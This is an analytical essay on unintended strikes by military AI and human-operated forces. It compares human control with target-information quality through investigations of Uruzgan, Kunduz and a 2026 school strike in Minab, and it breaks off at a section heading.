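# Human control and information quality as safeguards against unintended engagements by military AI

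## What an unintended engagement is and which two safeguards are proposed

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to search sensor data for possible targets, rank them and, in some weapons, carry out the attack. Some of the resulting strikes hit people or objects that nobody on the attacking side meant to hit. The military term for such a strike is an "unintended engagement", where "engagement" means an attack on a particular target. These strikes and the two safeguards proposed against them are much older than AI. The first safeguard is human control, under which a person approves or supervises each use of force and can stop it. The second is information quality, which means getting the facts behind a strike right before a person or a machine acts on them.

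### What counts as unintended

The US Department of Defense defines an unintended engagement in the glossary of Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), its policy for developing and using weapons with autonomous functions. An unintended engagement happens when American forces use force on people or things that the commander or the weapon's operator "did not intend to be the targets". The definition also includes collateral damage, meaning harm to civilians or their property near a real target, but only where the harm goes beyond what the law of war, the rules of engagement (a force's own orders on when it may fire) and the commander's intent allow. For example, if a commander lawfully accepts that a strike will probably kill two bystanders, the strike falls outside the definition if it kills two, but probably inside it if it kills twenty.

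The directive is meant to make unintended engagements rarer, and the Federation of American Scientists noted the same aim in the 2012 directive that preceded it. The Department wants to reduce these engagements to "acceptable levels" while its forces still carry out their missions, and it rules out reaching zero by holding fire altogether.

In *Symposium on Military AI and the Law of Armed Conflict*, Tsvetelina van Benthem, an international lawyer at Oxford, defines unintended engagements somewhat differently, as those whose "modality or consequences" the party to the conflict did not intend. A party intends something if it desires it or foresees it as virtually certain. This definition covers how an attack unfolds as well as whom it hits, and it depends on the intentions of the whole warring party, whereas the Department's depends on those of commanders and operators. Van Benthem lists malfunctioning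 weapons and mistaken attacks on protected people and objects as the most frequent kinds.

The two wordings can give different results in one important case. Suppose an analyst reports that a building is an enemy command post, and a commander approves the strike. The missile lands within a metre of the chosen coordinates, but the building turns out to be a clinic. The commander chose that building, so a literal reader of the American definition could conclude that nothing unintended took place. But the commander meant to destroy a command post, and there was none, so in another sense the strike was unintended. Van Benthem's wording covers this case outright, while the Department's covers it only if "target" means the thing the commander believed was there.

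The broader reading seems better, because without it the definition could miss some of the best-known wrong strikes. Van Benthem lists among these the 1999 bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, the 2015 attack on a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz and the August 2021 drone strike on civilians in Kabul. The clinic case also fits poorly with the Department's idea of a "failure", which is a system's loss of intended function or its inability to perform as designed. The Department includes jamming, decoys, coding errors and human error among the possible causes, but the missile that hit the clinic performed exactly as designed. A force could therefore keep hitting the wrong buildings even if its weapons never failed in this sense.

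The clinic case is usually called misidentification, which means attacking a person or object in the false belief that it is a military target. Misidentification differs from harm to bystanders near a real target and needs different remedies. A smaller warhead may spare bystanders, but it does little for a family whose house the attacker mistook for a barracks.

Misidentification is an easy mistake to make because a target's function usually can't be observed directly. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* distinguishes a target's physical characteristics, which the senses or sensors can detect, from its functional ones, meaning what it does for the enemy. The Air Force concedes that working out a target's function can involve speculation. A camera can confirm that a two-storey building stands at a given spot, but planners must mostly infer whether the people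 inside are planning attacks or treating patients.

### From sighting to strike

Targeting is the work of choosing and ranking targets and matching a response to each. The American version appears in the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018) as a cycle of six phases, running from the commander's objectives to an assessment of the results. Those phases follow the needs of military planners. For tracing an error it is easier to follow a single target through the process:

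1. **Find.** A drone, a satellite, an intercepted call or an informant yields a possible target. The commander has already issued priorities and criteria for identifying targets.
2. **Develop.** Analysts work out what the object does for the adversary, how it fits into a larger system and what kind of action would have the desired effect. Their findings go into a target folder.
3. **Vet.** Intelligence staff check that the information in the folder is accurate and current. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *CJCSI 3370.01B* (2016), an instruction on target development, includes a timeframe for "expedited" vetting.
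4. **Approve.** The commander, or someone to whom the commander has delegated the power, validates the target and approves its place on a prioritised list. Military lawyers advise on the law of war and the rules of engagement, and civil affairs staff advise on protected sites.
5. **Strike.** Planners assign a unit and a weapon, and the unit carries out the attack.
6. **Assess.** Staff judge what the strike did, and their findings shape the next round.

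The steps can overlap, and the time available for them varies widely. In deliberate targeting, staff know about the target in advance and schedule an attack on it. Dynamic targeting deals with targets that turn up too late for the plan, usually within the current 24-hour period, so staff have only hours or minutes to answer the same questions about what the object is.

AI can enter this process in two different places. A decision-support system is software that finds, ranks or describes possible targets for humans who decide. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two jobs that such systems do. Some process intelligence, which is part of finding and developing targets. For example, MetaConstellation, from the US company Palantir, merges satellite, radar, acoustic and other data and tracks vehicles and structures in it. Others nominate targets, a step much closer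 to approval. Israel's Lavender gives individuals a risk score based on data such as phone patterns, social media connections and frequent changes of address, and flags the highest scorers for possible attack. Its companion, Gospel, does similar work for buildings and infrastructure. Israel maintains that a human operator must approve any lethal or destructive action.

With decision support, a person still decides whether to strike, but the software shapes what that person sees. Wood and colleagues point out that an intelligence tool and a nomination tool can make the same mistake. But a nomination is already close to a decision, so people may hand over to it the judgment they are supposed to exercise themselves. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite contrary evidence, makes this more likely.

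The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets with no further action by an operator. The 2012 version used the term "human operator"; Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that the Department had since dropped the word "human", though it also defined an operator as a person. Such a weapon changes the order of the steps, because the last required human decision comes before the weapon has picked its target. Someone decides to release it in a certain area, for a certain time, against a certain sort of object, but no analyst examines the particular truck that it then finds. The weapon's onboard systems identify the target, and how well they do so depends on the sensors, the software and how well the people who released the weapon understood the area.

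Such weapons have existed for decades. The Israeli Harpy drone has been able to detect and attack radar emitters on its own since the early 1990s, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026), which also matches the Pentagon's categories to the "loop" language common among academics. In rough terms:

| Pentagon category | Common name | Who or what selects the target | What the operator does |
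|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | Human in the loop | The operator | Chooses each target, or a specific group of targets |
| Operator-supervised autonomous | Human on the loop | The weapon | Watches and can stop an engagement |
| Autonomous, without supervision | Human out of the loop | The weapon | Decides whether to activate it |

The boundaries between the categories are less firm than they look in a table. A "specific target group" can be a particular formation of enemy tanks, but the Department of Defense excludes a general class such as one model of tank. Just Security raises the case of a drone swarm sent against a formation that scouts saw twenty minutes earlier. If the tanks have scattered by the time the swarm arrives, the definition doesn't settle whether the drones may hunt them one by one. A weapon's category can also depend on how a force uses it. The US arms maker Anduril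 markets its Altius drones as having an operator on the loop, but its chief executive said in 2023 that the operator still had to make the final call on each target.

### The two safeguards

Human supervision means that a person approves, monitors or can stop a use of force, even if they do not fire the weapon themselves. Puscas (2022), in *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a study for the UN's disarmament research institute, describes three practical ways of exercising control: limits on the weapon, such as the types of target it may attack; limits on where it operates; and interaction with the weapon during use. A military can combine them, for instance by restricting an air-defence gun to incoming missiles while an operator watches it and can switch it off.

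Information quality has four parts, which are easiest to see with a building that an intelligence file lists as a barracks:

- *Accuracy*: whether the building at those coordinates really is a barracks.
- *Currency*: whether it still is. The soldiers may have left last spring and a school may have moved in.
- *Completeness*: whether the file has everything that matters, including the families who shelter in the basement.
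- *Delivery*: whether the facts reach the person or system that decides. An aid agency may have reported the school to one headquarters while a different one plans the strike.

The facts that matter include those about the weapon itself. Van Benthem compares an autonomous weapon with a rifle, since nobody controls a bullet after it leaves the barrel either. The rifle is manageable because people understand how air resistance, muzzle velocity and the bullet's shape affect where it lands. Users of an AI weapon may lack the equivalent knowledge, so a force needs reliable data on how the weapon performs and how it interacts with its operators and surroundings.

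People still have to turn good information into an understanding of the situation, which specialists call situational awareness. The standard account, which Puscas takes from the human-factors researcher Mica Endsley, has three levels, and a person can succeed at one and fail at the next. Perception is noticing what is present, such as the location and type of enemy forces in an area. Comprehension is understanding what it means, such as how the appearance of several enemy aircraft affects the commander's objectives. Projection is anticipating what comes next, such as where and how those aircraft will attack.

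The shooting-down of Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988 is an example of an unintended engagement. The crew of the US warship *Vincennes* mistook the airliner for a fighter jet. Puscas attributes the mistake partly to an overcomplicated display, which made controllers think the aircraft was descending towards them when it was not, and partly to too much trust in the ship's Aegis combat system. Better data would not necessarily have helped, because the crew misread the data they had.

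### Meaningful human control already includes information

The phrase "meaningful human control" has circulated since 2013, when the campaign group Article 36 used it in a paper on British policy. It means that a human must make an informed, deliberate decision about the use of force and have real power to change it. The official American phrase, "appropriate levels of human judgment", is deliberately looser. According to Just Security, the US mission to the United Nations explained in 2016 that the right level depends on the setting.

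One influential attempt to make the idea precise came from Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*. They looked at what advocates of the phrase were asking for and at how soldiers, pilots and ships' crews actually use weapons, and arrived at three components:

1. Operators make informed, conscious decisions about the use of weapons.
2. Operators have enough information to ensure that their action is lawful, given what they know about the target, the weapon and the context.
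3. Engineers have designed and tested the weapon, and the force has trained its operators, so that the operators control its use effectively.

A thought experiment shows why meaningful human control requires information. A person in a room presses a button whenever a light bulb comes on, and each press fires a weapon. A human fires every shot, but the control is far from meaningful because the person knows nothing about what the shots are for or what they do. A fighter pilot who fires at an aircraft too far away to see also depends entirely on machines for a picture of the target. Horowitz and Scharre still count this as meaningful control because the pilot weighs the readings together with other knowledge about the weapon, the possible targets and the situation.

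The International Committee for Robot Arms Control, another campaign group, asked in 2014 for "full contextual and situational awareness of the target area". Horowitz and Scharre reject that standard because soldiers have fought without such awareness since at least the invention of the catapult. They prefer to require "adequate" information, Article 36's word, which they take to mean enough for an informed judgment about whether the attack is lawful. They do not require every person in the chain to have all the information. For example, a pilot who bombs a fixed target may rely on the people who selected it, provided that the pilot does not trust them blindly.

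The two safeguards therefore overlap by definition. Meaningful human control in this sense requires sufficient information, so an approval by somebody who knows nothing about the target does not qualify. Information also depends on control, because correct information protects people only if a person or a machine acts on it.

The overlap is not complete, though. Horowitz and Scharre measure sufficiency by what operators know, and operators can have good reason to believe something false, so information can be sufficient for a responsible decision and still lead to a wrong one. The commander who struck the clinic may have made a conscious decision, based on a folder that looked sound, with a well-tested missile and a trained crew. All three components could have been present even though the target was a clinic.

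### What the two sides disagree about

Almost everyone in this debate wants humans to be informed and databases to be supervised. They disagree about which safeguard, if strengthened, would actually prevent wrong strikes. If three officers approve a strike from the same outdated folder, a fourth officer with that folder is unlikely to change anything, but a phone call to somebody who has seen the building might. If the correct fact is already on the screen but the officer has only twenty seconds to decide, or no real power to refuse, the officer needs time and authority rather than more data. Definitions cannot settle which situation is more common, because that depends on how armed forces work in practice.

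People who put human control first argue that files and software will always contain unforeseen errors, and that a person who understands the situation and can refuse is the best chance of catching them. They also argue that somebody must remain answerable for the decision to use force. CNAS (2021), the Washington think tank that published Horowitz and Scharre's paper, combines both points in a set of principles meant to preserve human judgment and responsibility and so help minimize unintended engagements.

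Those who put information first argue that most wrong strikes begin with a false belief formed before the strike reaches the person who approves it, and that this person usually accepts the belief from the target folder. They conclude that a force should put its main effort into gathering and checking facts about targets, weapons and surroundings, and into learning from each attack. Van Benthem bases the duty to do so on the existing law of war and writes that a continuous loop of such information "may be one of the most robust safeguards against unintended engagements".

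## Finding the cause of wrong strikes

Armed forces investigate some of their mistakes, and the records can help trace the causes of wrong strikes. Larry Lewis, who had worked on American casualty data for years, used such records in *Redefining Human Control* (2018), a study for CNA, a non-profit research organisation separate from the think tank CNAS. CNA did the work under a US government contract. Lewis wrote for diplomats who had spent four years discussing autonomous weapons under a UN treaty, the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Many of them hoped that a human decision at the moment of firing would protect civilians. Lewis examined how such decisions had turned out in wars where soldiers and pilots made nearly all of them.

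### The CNA study

CNA found that misidentification led to about half of all civilian casualties caused by US forces in Afghanistan. It was as common a cause as harm to bystanders, which people often assume is the main one. In these cases, soldiers had linked intelligence to the wrong person, misread somebody's behaviour or appearance, or lost track of the situation.

In May 2011, for example, American soldiers at an observation post in Kunar province saw a small group digging and moving rocks on a nearby ridge. Insurgents had attacked the soldiers every day of the previous week. Nobody in the group wore a headscarf, so the soldiers took them all for men, and one person seemed to have a weapon slung over their back. The commander approved an attack in self-defence. It killed one girl and wounded four others, all aged 6 to 17. They had been cutting grass for their animals with sickles and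 carrying it in their headscarves.

Soldiers also misidentify each other. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, friendly fire accounted for 19 of 109 US casualties. Near Basra, two American pilots saw orange objects on a convoy and wondered whether they were panels marking friendly vehicles. They asked their controller, who told them no friendly forces were nearby. The pilots decided the objects were rockets and attacked, killing one British soldier and wounding four. At Nasiriyah, a Marine company called for air support without knowing that another company had crossed a bridge ahead of it. The pilots heard that no friendly forces were beyond the bridge, made at least eight attacks and killed at least ten marines.

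In both cases people asked the right question and got a false answer. CNA adds that friendly fire proved easier to reduce than civilian deaths, partly because friendly forces, unlike civilians, can share their positions and carry equipment that identifies them. This supports but doesn't prove the view that information is the better safeguard. American forces also improved training and procedures, and some of the decline in friendly fire may have come from the end of the early, high-intensity fighting, which is when most of the problem occurred.

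More sensors did not guarantee better information. A 2013 study by Lewis found that the rate of civilian casualty incidents in Afghanistan was ten times higher for drones than for crewed aircraft, despite the drones' high-resolution cameras and small warheads. CNA attributes the difference to a complicated chain of command and to units not sharing information, and it limits the finding to that period and setting. Forces had also adopted inadequate targeting procedures because they were confident in the drones' precision.

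Lewis concluded that negotiators should focus on reducing unintended engagements instead of on who fires the weapon. An early study of self-driving cars found that they crashed five times as often as ordinary cars, although other drivers were at fault every time. The self-driving cars obeyed the rules of the road but didn't anticipate bad driving. CNA argues that a weapon could similarly comply with the law of war and still hit the wrong people, so states should add protective practices that the law does not require. If autonomous weapons hit the wrong people less often than soldiers do, the law might oblige states to use them.

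Lewis still supports human control. CNA calls human judgment essential, but wants people to exercise it throughout targeting, from planning onwards. The main evidence is a set of changes that international forces in Afghanistan made from 2009, which let people make some decisions before they were under the pressure of an engagement. Much of what Lewis calls human control is therefore work on information that people do before anyone is about to fire.

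### How much weight the figures can bear

The "half" figure doesn't mean that better data would have prevented half of the casualties, because "misidentification" describes what happened without explaining why. The girls in Kunar and the marines at Nasiriyah were both misidentified. A message about the marines' position could have saved them, but it is hard to say which message would have saved the girls.

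CNA also gives no sample size or source for it. Crootof (2026), in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, quotes a version based on more than 2,000 incidents, but it says that misidentification caused half of all civilian harm incidents, while CNA counted casualties. An airstrike that kills twenty people is one incident but twenty casualties, so the two shares could easily differ. Either they match by coincidence or someone paraphrased loosely.

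The underlying records came from the military. Lewis was the lead analyst for an earlier study of Afghanistan, the U.S. Department of Defense's *Reducing and Mitigating Civilian Casualties* (2010), which describes its data as ranging from robust to nonexistent. The headquarters cell that tracked casualties had a handful of staff, relied on reports from the units involved and could not check them. Those reports probably leave out some misidentifications. A unit may see that it has killed a child beside its target, but if it kills a farmer it believes is a fighter, it may simply report a dead fighter. If so, the true share could be higher than half.

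Strikes that somebody decided against went largely uncounted, because troops were required to report almost exclusively bad outcomes. This gap in the records matters more for the debate about human control. In Kandahar City, for example, a car sped out of a side street straight at a military convoy. The soldiers saw that the driver was distracted by an argument with his wife, and one of them called "brace for impact!" and let the car hit them. The U.S. Department of Defense team learned of such cases only by talking to troops. Without a full count of how often people correctly held fire, Lewis could show that they make mistakes when deciding whether to shoot, but not how many mistakes they prevent.

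The evidence also comes from one military and mostly from counterinsurgency, where fighters wear no uniform and live among civilians. CNA notes that Iraqi soldiers were easier to tell from civilians in 2003 because the soldiers wore uniforms and usually stayed away from populated areas. The share of misidentifications might be quite different in a war between two regular armies. American forces also made this error outside Afghanistan. The New York Times' *Hidden Pentagon Records Reveal Patterns of Failure in Deadly Airstrikes* describes a 2015 strike in Ramadi, Iraq, after American forces saw a man dragging an "unknown heavy object", which was in fact a child, into a fighting position.

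Finally, the cases predate the use of AI to find targets on a large scale. Crootof expects AI to multiply old errors and add new ones, because it lets an operator attack more targets and makes false conclusions look precise. That seems likely, but we can't estimate the size of the increase from the Afghanistan figures.

### Uruzgan, February 2010

Following one strike closely is the best way to see how the causes interact. On 21 February 2010, American helicopters attacked three vehicles full of civilians in Uruzgan province. The Los Angeles Times later obtained the official record of what the Americans said to each other that morning, and Cloud, Moore and Welsh (2011) published it as *Transcripts of U.S. drone attack*. The times below come from Cloud's reconstruction, reprinted in The Week's *Anatomy of a tragic error*.

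A dozen US special forces soldiers had landed near the village of Khod at night to search for insurgents. A few miles away, more than two dozen Afghans were driving towards the main highway, among them shopkeepers, students, people seeking medical treatment and families with small children. The Army captain in command on the ground had the power to order an airstrike but could not see the vehicles. For most of the morning he depended on a Predator drone with a crew in Nevada. Imagery analysts in Florida, known as screeners, also watched the drone's video. They had no direct line to the captain, so they typed their observations to the Predator crew, and the pilot passed them on by radio.

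At 5:08 a.m. the crew of an AC-130 gunship saw two of the drivers flash their headlights. Six minutes later the ground unit replied that its commander intended to destroy the vehicles and the people in them. The commander still needed "positive identification", meaning evidence that the people carried weapons and posed an imminent threat. From then on the watchers were looking for evidence to support a conclusion they already had. At 5:15 the Predator pilot thought he saw a rifle, though the camera operator said it might be just a warm spot on the infrared image.

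At 5:37 a screener reported at least one child. The camera operator did not believe children would be out at that hour, and the pilot complained that the screeners were quick to call children but not rifles. He then told the ground unit about "a possible rifle and two possible children". When the travellers stopped to pray at 6:15, the crew took this as a sign they were Taliban. Intercepted phone calls suggested that a Taliban unit was gathering for an attack, and the crew assumed the convoy was that unit.

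At 7:38 the pilot reported 21 men of military age, no women and two possible children. The ground unit asked whether the children were toddlers or teenagers, and the camera operator answered that they looked more like adolescents. Two minutes later the captain declared positive identification, citing weapons, the make-up of the group and the intercepted calls, although nobody had clearly identified a weapon. The pilot added that a screener now reported only one teenager, and the ground unit's radio operator replied that a twelve- or thirteen-year-old with a weapon was just as dangerous.

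By 8:43, when commanders sent two Kiowa helicopters into position, the convoy had turned away from Khod. It was 12 miles from the soldiers according to Cloud, and about 7 according to CNA. The Predator crew thought the convoy was trying to outflank the soldiers. Shortly before 9 a.m. the captain called in the strike, and the helicopters hit the first and third vehicles with missiles.

The helicopter pilots then saw people running from the vehicles in brightly coloured clothes, which in Afghanistan usually indicate women. They stopped firing and, CNA reports, radioed that they might have hit civilians. *U.S. releases Uruzgan investigation findings* (2010), the official account from U.S. Forces-Afghanistan, put the toll at up to 23 dead and 12 injured. The Week gives a US count of 15 or 16 dead, while village elders counted 23, including boys aged three and four.

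The official findings point mainly to poor information as the cause. The captain lacked a clear understanding of who was in the vehicles, where they were and where they were going. The drone crew ignored or downplayed signs that the convoy was harmless, and two command posts that should have analysed the situation failed to warn him. He had waited several hours before acting, so he had both the time and the authority that advocates of human control ask for. But the investigators concluded that the drone crew and the command posts had "wasted" those hours, as quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. report faults drone crew, command posts in Afghan civilian deaths* (2010).

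According to the transcript, however, the ground force did hear about children, but in a weakened form. The pilot added the word "possible", and small children became teenagers. CNA writes that the ground force did not know that the analysts had reported children, but the transcript is the better evidence because it records what people said at the time. It also makes the case harder to solve with a better data link alone. A direct line to the screeners would have prevented the crew from weakening their reports, but the screeners were also unsure of the children's number and ages, and the captain's side had voiced its intent to destroy the vehicles before anyone mentioned children.

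The way the attack ended supports human supervision. The helicopter pilots, rather than a database or an analyst, stopped it because they understood what they saw and could act on it at once. An autonomous weapon in their place would have needed software that treated bright clothing as a reason to break off. But the pilots saw the clothing only after the missiles had struck, and other people had watched the same vehicles for hours without seeing civilians in them. Having a human observer was therefore not enough. The pilots also had fresh evidence that had not passed through the Predator crew's interpretation.

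### Kunduz, October 2015

The watchers at Uruzgan were unsure what they were seeing, but at Kunduz the American military already had the correct information. An AC-130 gunship attacked a trauma hospital run by Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) in the early hours of 3 October 2015, although Defense Department databases had listed the hospital as a protected site for a year. MSF had also sent the hospital's coordinates to several headquarters in the days before the attack.

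U.S. Forces-Afghanistan's *Investigation Report of the Airstrike on the Medecins Sans Frontieres* (2015) traces how that knowledge failed to reach the aircraft. The crew took off 69 minutes early, without the usual briefing material, and a communications system failed on the way. The intended target was a Taliban-held compound. The crew entered its coordinates, which pointed to an empty field, partly because the aircraft had moved away to avoid a missile threat. The crew then picked out a large compound about 300 metres away, which was the hospital, and asked the ground force whether it was the target. The ground force took 15 seconds to say yes. The ground commander had asked his Afghan partners, and nobody on the American side could see the building.

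The crew watched the hospital for 68 minutes. At one point they re-entered the coordinates and found the correct compound, but a vague description of the target seemed to fit the hospital better. They never checked the hospital's location against the no-strike list, the military's register of protected sites. They sent the coordinates to a headquarters at Bagram just before firing, but The Washington Times (2015) reported that nobody there checked the list either. The gunship fired 211 rounds in half an hour. MSF staff began calling American officials 11 minutes into the attack, but their message took about another 19 minutes to stop it. The investigators counted 30 dead, but Doctors Without Borders (2016), MSF's American branch, counted 42.

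Checking the no-strike list could have saved the hospital, which makes Kunduz a strong case for putting information first. Human restraint could also have saved it, even without the list. The crew saw no hostile act from anyone in the compound, and one of them worried aloud that the instructions were vague. The controller on the ground declared nine people there hostile without being able to see them, which U.S. Forces-Afghanistan found directly violated the command's guidance. If either the crew or the controller had applied the rules on when to fire, the gunship should have held its fire, whatever the building was.

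### Six ways a strike can go wrong

These cases and a few others suggest six types of failure, each of which calls for something different from the two safeguards.

| Failure | Example | What better information could do | What human supervision could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Never collected:** nobody gathered the fact | Kunar: the soldiers seem not to have known that girls cut grass on the ridge | Observe the place long enough to learn what is normal there | Notice the gap and wait, but not supply the fact |
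| **Out of date:** the fact was once true | A barracks that has become a school | Date every record and check it again before a strike | Ask how old the record is |
| **Not delivered:** somebody knew, but not the person deciding | Kunduz; Nasiriyah | Put protected sites and friendly positions in front of the crew | Help only if the reviewer has another source |
| **Misread:** the evidence arrived and people misunderstood it | Uruzgan; Basra | Add context and show the analysts' doubts | Bring in someone who has not yet formed a view |
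| **Misclassified by a machine:** software gave an object the wrong label | A Patriot air-defence battery that took a US Navy jet for a missile in 2003 | Test the software and compare it with other sensors | Check the label against the raw data, given enough time |
| **Wrongly executed:** the decision was sound but the force hit something else | A crew that enters the wrong coordinates | Read the coordinates back and test the weapon | Watch the attack and abort it |

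A person at the trigger is a weak safeguard against the first three failures. The file looks the same whether or not it is wrong, so a careful officer who rereads it will usually reach the same conclusion. Refusing to strike on thin evidence is valuable, but the officer can do so only if they know the evidence is thin. The 2026 strike on a school in Minab, Iran, may be an example of these failures, since Crootof thinks insufficient or inappropriate data probably led to it.

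A second person can help most when the error is a misreading, provided they examine the evidence independently. At Kunduz, the navigator repeatedly asked for confirmation, but every answer came from people who could not see the compound. When software makes the mistake, human review depends on whether the operator checks the evidence behind the label. The crew of the *Vincennes* did not do this. Crootof points out that the combat system had labelled the airliner a fighter, although a fighter is half the size.

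Most real strikes don't fit into a single row. At Kunduz, the list did not reach the crew, the crew misread the compound, and the gunship hit a building that the ground commander had not meant to attack. U.S. Central Command's *Summary of the Airstrike on the MSF Trauma Center in Kunduz, Afghanistan* attributes the strike to a combination of human errors, made worse by process and equipment failures. Such combinations make causes hard to count, because the same strike becomes a case for better information if an investigator lists it under "not delivered" and a case for better human judgment if the investigator lists it under "misread".

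## Keeping target records correct and getting them to those who decide

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, at least two cruise missiles hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The strike bears directly on the argument about information quality. The American military had plenty of satellite imagery, several layers of review and an AI system that helped to choose targets. It still destroyed a school that had a website and years of online presence, as Reuters reported in *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence* (The Business Standard). The Pentagon has not published its investigation, so much of the evidence comes from officials who spoke to reporters anonymously.

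### The school and the base

The Shajareh Tayyebeh school stood on the same block as a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's armed forces. Its building had once been part of that base. The New York Times (2026) found from satellite images that a fence went up to separate the building from the base sometime between 2013 and 2016. Watchtowers near the building disappeared, three public entrances opened, a painted sports field appeared on the asphalt, and the walls were painted blue and pink. It isn't clear exactly when the school opened there.

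On 11 March The New York Times reported a military investigation's preliminary finding that the United States was responsible. Officers at US Central Command, the headquarters running the war, had created the target coordinates from outdated data supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA). The DIA had labelled the school building itself as a military target. The missiles therefore seem to have hit what the planners chose, which makes Minab a misidentification, like the imagined case of the clinic that a commander took for a command post. The term "collateral damage", which Air Force Times suggests might apply, would fit only if the planners had aimed at the base and hit the school by accident.

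Counts of the dead range from 156 to 182. Iranian state media gave the highest count, 168 children and 14 adults, according to Cohen's CNN article *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*. Other Iranian officials said in March that at least 175 people had died. In April the local prosecutor lowered the figure to 156: 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a pharmacy technician and a six-month-old fetus. Airwars (2026), a non-profit that records civilian harm, identified at least 157 dead by name, 123 of them children aged 13 or younger. A UN fact-finding mission, which found reasonable grounds to call the strike a war crime, gave the same numbers for total deaths and for children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

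The best-supported total is therefore about 157 deaths. The prosecutor said the earlier count of all the dead was 168, so some reports of "168 children" may have mistaken that total for the number of children killed. Reporters usually describe the school as a girls' school, but 73 of the 120 pupils on the prosecutor's list were boys.

### How the target database works

Central Command's planners started from a record someone else had written. The DIA maintains the Pentagon's main store of such records, the Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB), which holds what American agencies have collected about other countries' armed forces and infrastructure. Each potential target has a "basic encyclopedia" number, which Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?* mentions in its account of the strike.

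MIDB dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual input, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times investigation. When a fence goes up around a building in Iran, the record stays the same until an analyst notices the fence, works out what it means and enters the change, which may not happen for years. The DIA had historically given Iran's missiles, China and North Korea priority over Iran's navy, so a provincial naval base was probably low on the list. In Syria in the mid-2010s, some target data was 10 or 20 years old. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, pointed out long-standing deficiencies in the system in 2020.

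The blogger dolos offers a plausible account of how the old label survived in *27 Years Later, Still Bombing the Wrong Targets*. The whole compound probably got its number before 2013, when it was a legitimate military target. Planners then probably wrote specific aim points, including the future school, into a contingency plan for a war with Iran and filed the plan away. This is the blogger's inference, but it fits the reported facts. If it is right, the most important judgment about the building predated the war by more than a decade.

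The same weakness contributed to the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, which killed three people. The CIA used outdated maps and mistook the embassy for the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency, and military planners assumed that the CIA had verified the site. George Tenet, then the CIA's director, told a congressional committee that database maintenance was basic to intelligence work but had suffered because the agency had too few people for all its tasks.

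In 2018, the DIA began work on a replacement for MIDB, the Machine-assisted Analytic Rapid-repository System (MARS), which uses AI and should automate much of the upkeep. In October 2024, only certain locations had access, and the agency expected full operation in 2026, about a year late, according to Defense One's *DIA's AI-powered intel repository will be fully operational about a year late*. The Los Angeles Times reports a longer delay, with the transition years behind schedule.

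MARS might not have saved the school even if it had arrived on time. A modern database can show a correction to every user at once, but only after the correction has been entered. The Decoder reports that at least two other intelligence databases have never been connected to the official one. In 2024, Doug Cossa, the DIA's chief information officer, described the challenge ahead as combining data into one picture while each agency and military branch was still working on its own systems.

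### Seven years of missed chances

In 2019 an analyst flagged in a digital intelligence tool that the site in Minab had changed. The tool had no link to the official target database, so the note never reached the commanders. People reviewed the building several times afterwards, but nobody updated the record. US senator Kaine (2026) complained to the defense secretary that the school "continued to be revalidated as a legitimate military target".

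Those reviews are harder to explain than the lost note, because even without the analyst's opinion, the reviewers could have formed their own by looking at the site. The Decoder, citing The New York Times, says the imagery was seven years old, which would date it to about 2019. Yet *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a partisan newsletter piece with an overstated headline that summarises a Bloomberg investigation from September, reports that an image from 2018 already showed painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings. If both dates are right, even the old picture should have shown a school. The reviewers may not have examined it closely, or they may only have checked that the buildings were still standing.

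Central Command also had a duty to check what the DIA sent. When the DIA's data is old, intelligence officers are supposed to compare it with newer satellite imagery from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), a Semafor article based partly on interviews with former military officials, describes another review of each target in the last 24 to 48 hours before a strike. A reviewer who spots something odd can ask for software to compare old and new images pixel by pixel. But a reviewer who sees only the old information has little reason to ask, and it's unclear whether anyone requested this comparison for Minab.

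CNN reported a more serious failure in July. Senior commanders had approved strikes in Iran despite warnings that the intelligence behind potential targets was severely out of date. Two of Cohen's sources attributed this to "expediency" in the rush to provide targets for the start of the war. The warnings were part of the Pentagon's target-development platform and repeatedly called for the old intelligence to be verified again, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). Analysts could not update everything before the attack began.

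Target vetting is meant to catch this kind of mistake, but it is optional under American doctrine. Central Command reviewed its targets before the campaign, but it's unclear whether anyone started formal vetting. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that it would be unthinkable for a commander to skip vetting on the first day of a new campaign. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who led the Pentagon's AI programme Project Maven, saw no excuse for a command that fails to verify its intelligence. He also said that targeting had declined as a career field during two decades of counterterrorism, and that in 2017 he could barely find people to do the work.

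The claim that time was short deserves some scepticism. Albergotti describes the compound, which was not going to move, as a deliberate target, so planners had time to check it. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours because their leaders had ordered an extensive assault. If checking one target against a recent image takes an hour, 25 analysts could check 1,000 targets in a 40-hour working week. The true figure may be much higher, since working out what a building is used for can take far longer than looking at it. But the DIA and its imagery counterpart have dozens or even hundreds of analysts at the military's commands, so commanders could probably have had every target checked if they had started earlier or struck fewer on the first day.

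### The dispute over AI's part

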